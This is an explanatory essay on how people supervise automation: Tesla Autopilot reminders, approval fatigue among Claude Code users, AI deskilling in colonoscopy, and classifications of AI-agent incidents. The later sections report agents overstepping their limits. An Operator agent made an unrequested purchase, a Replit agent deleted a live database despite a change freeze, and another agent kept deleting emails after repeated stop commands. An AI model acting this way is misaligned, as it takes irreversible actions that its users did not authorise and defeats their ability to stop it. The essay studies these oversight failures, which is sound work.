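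Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers respond to reminders. They gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot judged whether drivers were attentive by the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it usually went through these stages:

1. A message and a flashing blue light tell the driver to turn the wheel slightly.
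2. The light flashes faster and the car sounds a tone.
3. The car sounds two tones.
4. The tone becomes continuous, the car slows down, and the driver can't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Drivers using Autopilot received 3,858 attention reminders on 1,233 trips. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel (Malay Mail, 2024). As the month went on, they responded faster, and fewer reminders reached the later stages. But they also triggered more first-stage reminders and spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Sixteen times, a driver failed to respond for so long that the car locked them out of Autopilot.

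Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated. The drivers had formed a good mental model of the reminders, but not necessarily a better understanding of Autopilot. If the first reminder comes after 30 seconds and the first tone a few seconds later, a driver who always nudges the wheel promptly will never hear the tone, even if she spends most of each 30-second interval reading messages. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 900 metres in that interval. Her nudge is about as quick as drivers' first responses in simulators and, like them, is little evidence of whether she knows what is around the car.

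The Model 3 had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. If the system tracked drivers' eyes, a nudge of the steering wheel would be less likely to pass for attention, although drivers might learn to glance up at the right intervals instead.

New users may be more attentive than usual at first. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reported a study in which drivers responded to signals as a secondary task. At first, their responses suggested a higher workload with partial automation than without it, which the researchers interpreted as closer attention to the road. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, which describes the same study, reports that after six to eight weeks of practice, attention under automation had fallen on a simple stretch of highway. Recordings of brain activity showed no sign that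 automation reduced workload or engagement. Drivers who relax only on easy roads may be adjusting sensibly, but the cars also gave more warnings as drivers gained experience, so some had probably relaxed too much.

These comparisons are imperfect because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they use it mostly on easy roads, they might look away more on those roads even without it. Stapel, Happee and colleagues partly addressed this by recording drivers for a month without automation, then for two months in which they could use it as they liked. The two IIHS studies, with 29 and 14 drivers, were far too small to show whether the extra distraction led to crashes.

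### How people supervise coding agents

Users of coding agents, which write and run computer code, also supervise differently as they gain experience. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can choose to approve everything automatically, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users:

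| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

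One interpretation is that vigilance falls with experience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to the requests. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests, while the blog post *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) gives 97%. Both discuss Anthropic's data. On this view, users had already stopped checking requests closely before they switched to automatic approval.

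Anthropic's researchers prefer another interpretation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Supervising this way can be sensible, because under the checking rule a check has little value if the error would be easy to undo, and programmers can usually test code before they release it. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a user who approves everything automatically will also approve the rare deletion that can't be undone.

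### What would separate falling vigilance from sensible supervision

A user with a high approval rate may be supervising an agent well or missing bad requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and the user refuses 30 times, an approval rate of 97%. She supervised it perfectly if those 30 requests were the only bad ones, but if another 70 were also bad, she missed most of the bad requests.

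The rise in interruptions is better evidence of active supervision, but part of it may come from a change in how users object. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt. Suppose a new user refuses a request in six turns out of 100 and interrupts in another five. Later she approves everything automatically and interrupts in nine. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but the total number of turns in which she objects has fallen from 11 to nine.

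The experienced users may also differ from the new ones in other ways. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections, as Anthropic acknowledges. The agent had probably improved in the months between their first session and their 750th, and less intervention is reasonable if it makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

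Anthropic's data on its customers' agents are less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, one would expect more checking there. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, but this doesn't make errors any less likely. Anthropic used Claude to classify these actions and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages may be lower.

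Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. A user who waits for these questions is taking the agent's silence to mean that nothing needs their attention, much as an operator does with an alarm. The data don't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

Researchers could separate the two interpretations by measuring how many harmful actions users catch in time. With users' consent, they could plant harmless but recognisable mistakes in an agent's work and follow the same people from their first sessions to their 750th. If experienced users who approve everything automatically catch as many of the serious mistakes as they did when they approved each step, they have found a way to supervise with less effort. If they catch far fewer, their vigilance has fallen,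 even if they interrupt more often.

It would also help to record whether users open a changed file before approving it, and whether they interrupt the agent before or after it does damage. The strongest design would randomly assign new users to approve each step or to monitor the agent, which would avoid comparing people who chose different settings. The data should also separate kinds of request, since the blog post about the 97% approval rate also reports that users reject whole plans more often than single commands. Users may pay more attention when a decision matters more, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

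### Do doctors lose skill after routine use of AI?

Operators who hand over more of their work to automation may become worse at doing it themselves, as Bainbridge argued about process control in 1983. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors search for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and their performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

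Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with roughly three months afterwards, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations while doctors got used to it:

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
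|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After the 19 doctors began using AI regularly, the share of examinations without it in which they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. They also pointed out that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if regular use had made the doctors in them worse at examinations without it.

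Workload is a serious rival explanation for the study's result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could have shown whether they were hurrying.

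The result with the AI on also raises doubts about whether the doctors lost skill. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. A loss of skill partly offset by help from the AI might have produced this figure. But detection would also have fallen, with the AI on or off, if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

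Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who has begun to wait for the AI's marks may look less carefully on days without them. That would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, and perhaps much faster to correct.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

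| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after having the AI than before. There could still have been a moderate loss that the results did not show, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

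*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a single Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Over three years and 4,712 examinations, detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Three years is a much better test of gradual loss than three months. Together, these studies suggest that using AI regularly doesn't inevitably make doctors worse at detecting growths without it, but they can't rule out a loss for some doctors or with some systems.

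### When an agent does more than its user expected

Incident reports cover rarer and more dramatic failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can use websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent instead ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31 and charged his card.

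The journalist had misjudged who would decide whether to buy. A controller would make the same mistake if she thought her assistant was waiting for approval when it was already sending instructions to pilots. A confirmation step before every payment would have prevented the purchase. An instruction not to buy anything might also have helped, but agents don't always follow such instructions. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a business's live database even though its user had ordered a freeze on all changes.

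Specialists can also be wrong about a system's real state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. This happened because testers had told the models they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Stopping an agent can also be harder than its user expects. A director of alignment at Meta, whose job concerns keeping AI under control, saw an agent begin deleting her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She already understood what was happening when she sent the commands, so at that point she needed a stop command that worked rather than a more accurate picture of the situation.

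### Two classifications of failures

Wang and colleagues took their cases from two public databases of AI incidents, with 3,754 records in total. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged as "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the remaining cases against news reports, they had 695 incidents in which something had gone wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They defined agents broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants.

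They then grouped the incidents by what had broken down, revising the categories more than 16 times, and ended with 12 failure modes. Most of these correspond roughly to one of the three classes of team failure:

| Closest class | Failure modes, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent goes beyond the request (261); people can't tell where information came from (224); people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is (88); the agent's behaviour drifts over time (56); permissions for one purpose carry over to others (44); users can't see what the agent is doing (38) |
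| Misplaced trust | Nobody notices an error in time (152); users become dependent on the agent (54) |
| Workload | None directly, though having no time to intervene (60) comes closest |
| None of the three | Users can't easily pause or limit the agent (81); an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails (42); nobody can repair the damage (42) |

An incident can involve several modes, so the numbers add up to more than 695. The modes match the three classes only loosely. For example, an error may go unnoticed because the user trusted the agent too much, or because nothing on the screen revealed it. The clearest case of misplaced trust involves a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings. The car then drove under a lorry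 that was crossing the road.

Workload is probably missing because the databases draw on sources such as news stories, and a story about a deleted database may not mention how many other tasks the user was doing. Wang and colleagues also based their categories on what the reports described and did not infer people's mental states.

Ahmed and colleagues drew on published research instead of incidents. They combined studies from journalism and creative work, management, education and science, healthcare, and defence, and arranged the risks by whether they arise in dividing up the work, interacting, giving feedback, or long-term adoption. Their six clusters cover workload but not misunderstanding, almost the reverse of the incident classification. As an example of workload, they describe people who supervise several agents and receive more plausible outputs than they can check. Misunderstanding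 appears within the stages, for example when an unclear division of work leaves people unsure who has the authority to decide. The two classifications may differ more because of their sources than because of the failures themselves, since researchers can ask participants how hard they are working, while reporters mostly describe what an agent did.

Neither classification can show how common each failure is. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all, although none of the 23 needed a new category. The databases also contain only failures that somebody made public, and an agent's failure is more likely to make the news when it affects a journalist.

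Wang and colleagues found all 12 failure modes both among agents that involve the user at every step and among agents that work largely alone. They argued that giving an agent less autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. It is plausible that autonomy affects how agents fail. Of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene, 54 involved agents working largely alone, though Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences. Judging whether less autonomy prevents failures requires data on how often each kind of agent is used, because all 12 modes could appear in both groups even if closely supervised agents failed once in 10,000 sessions and independent ones once in 100. AI companies could supply the number of sessions from their logs.
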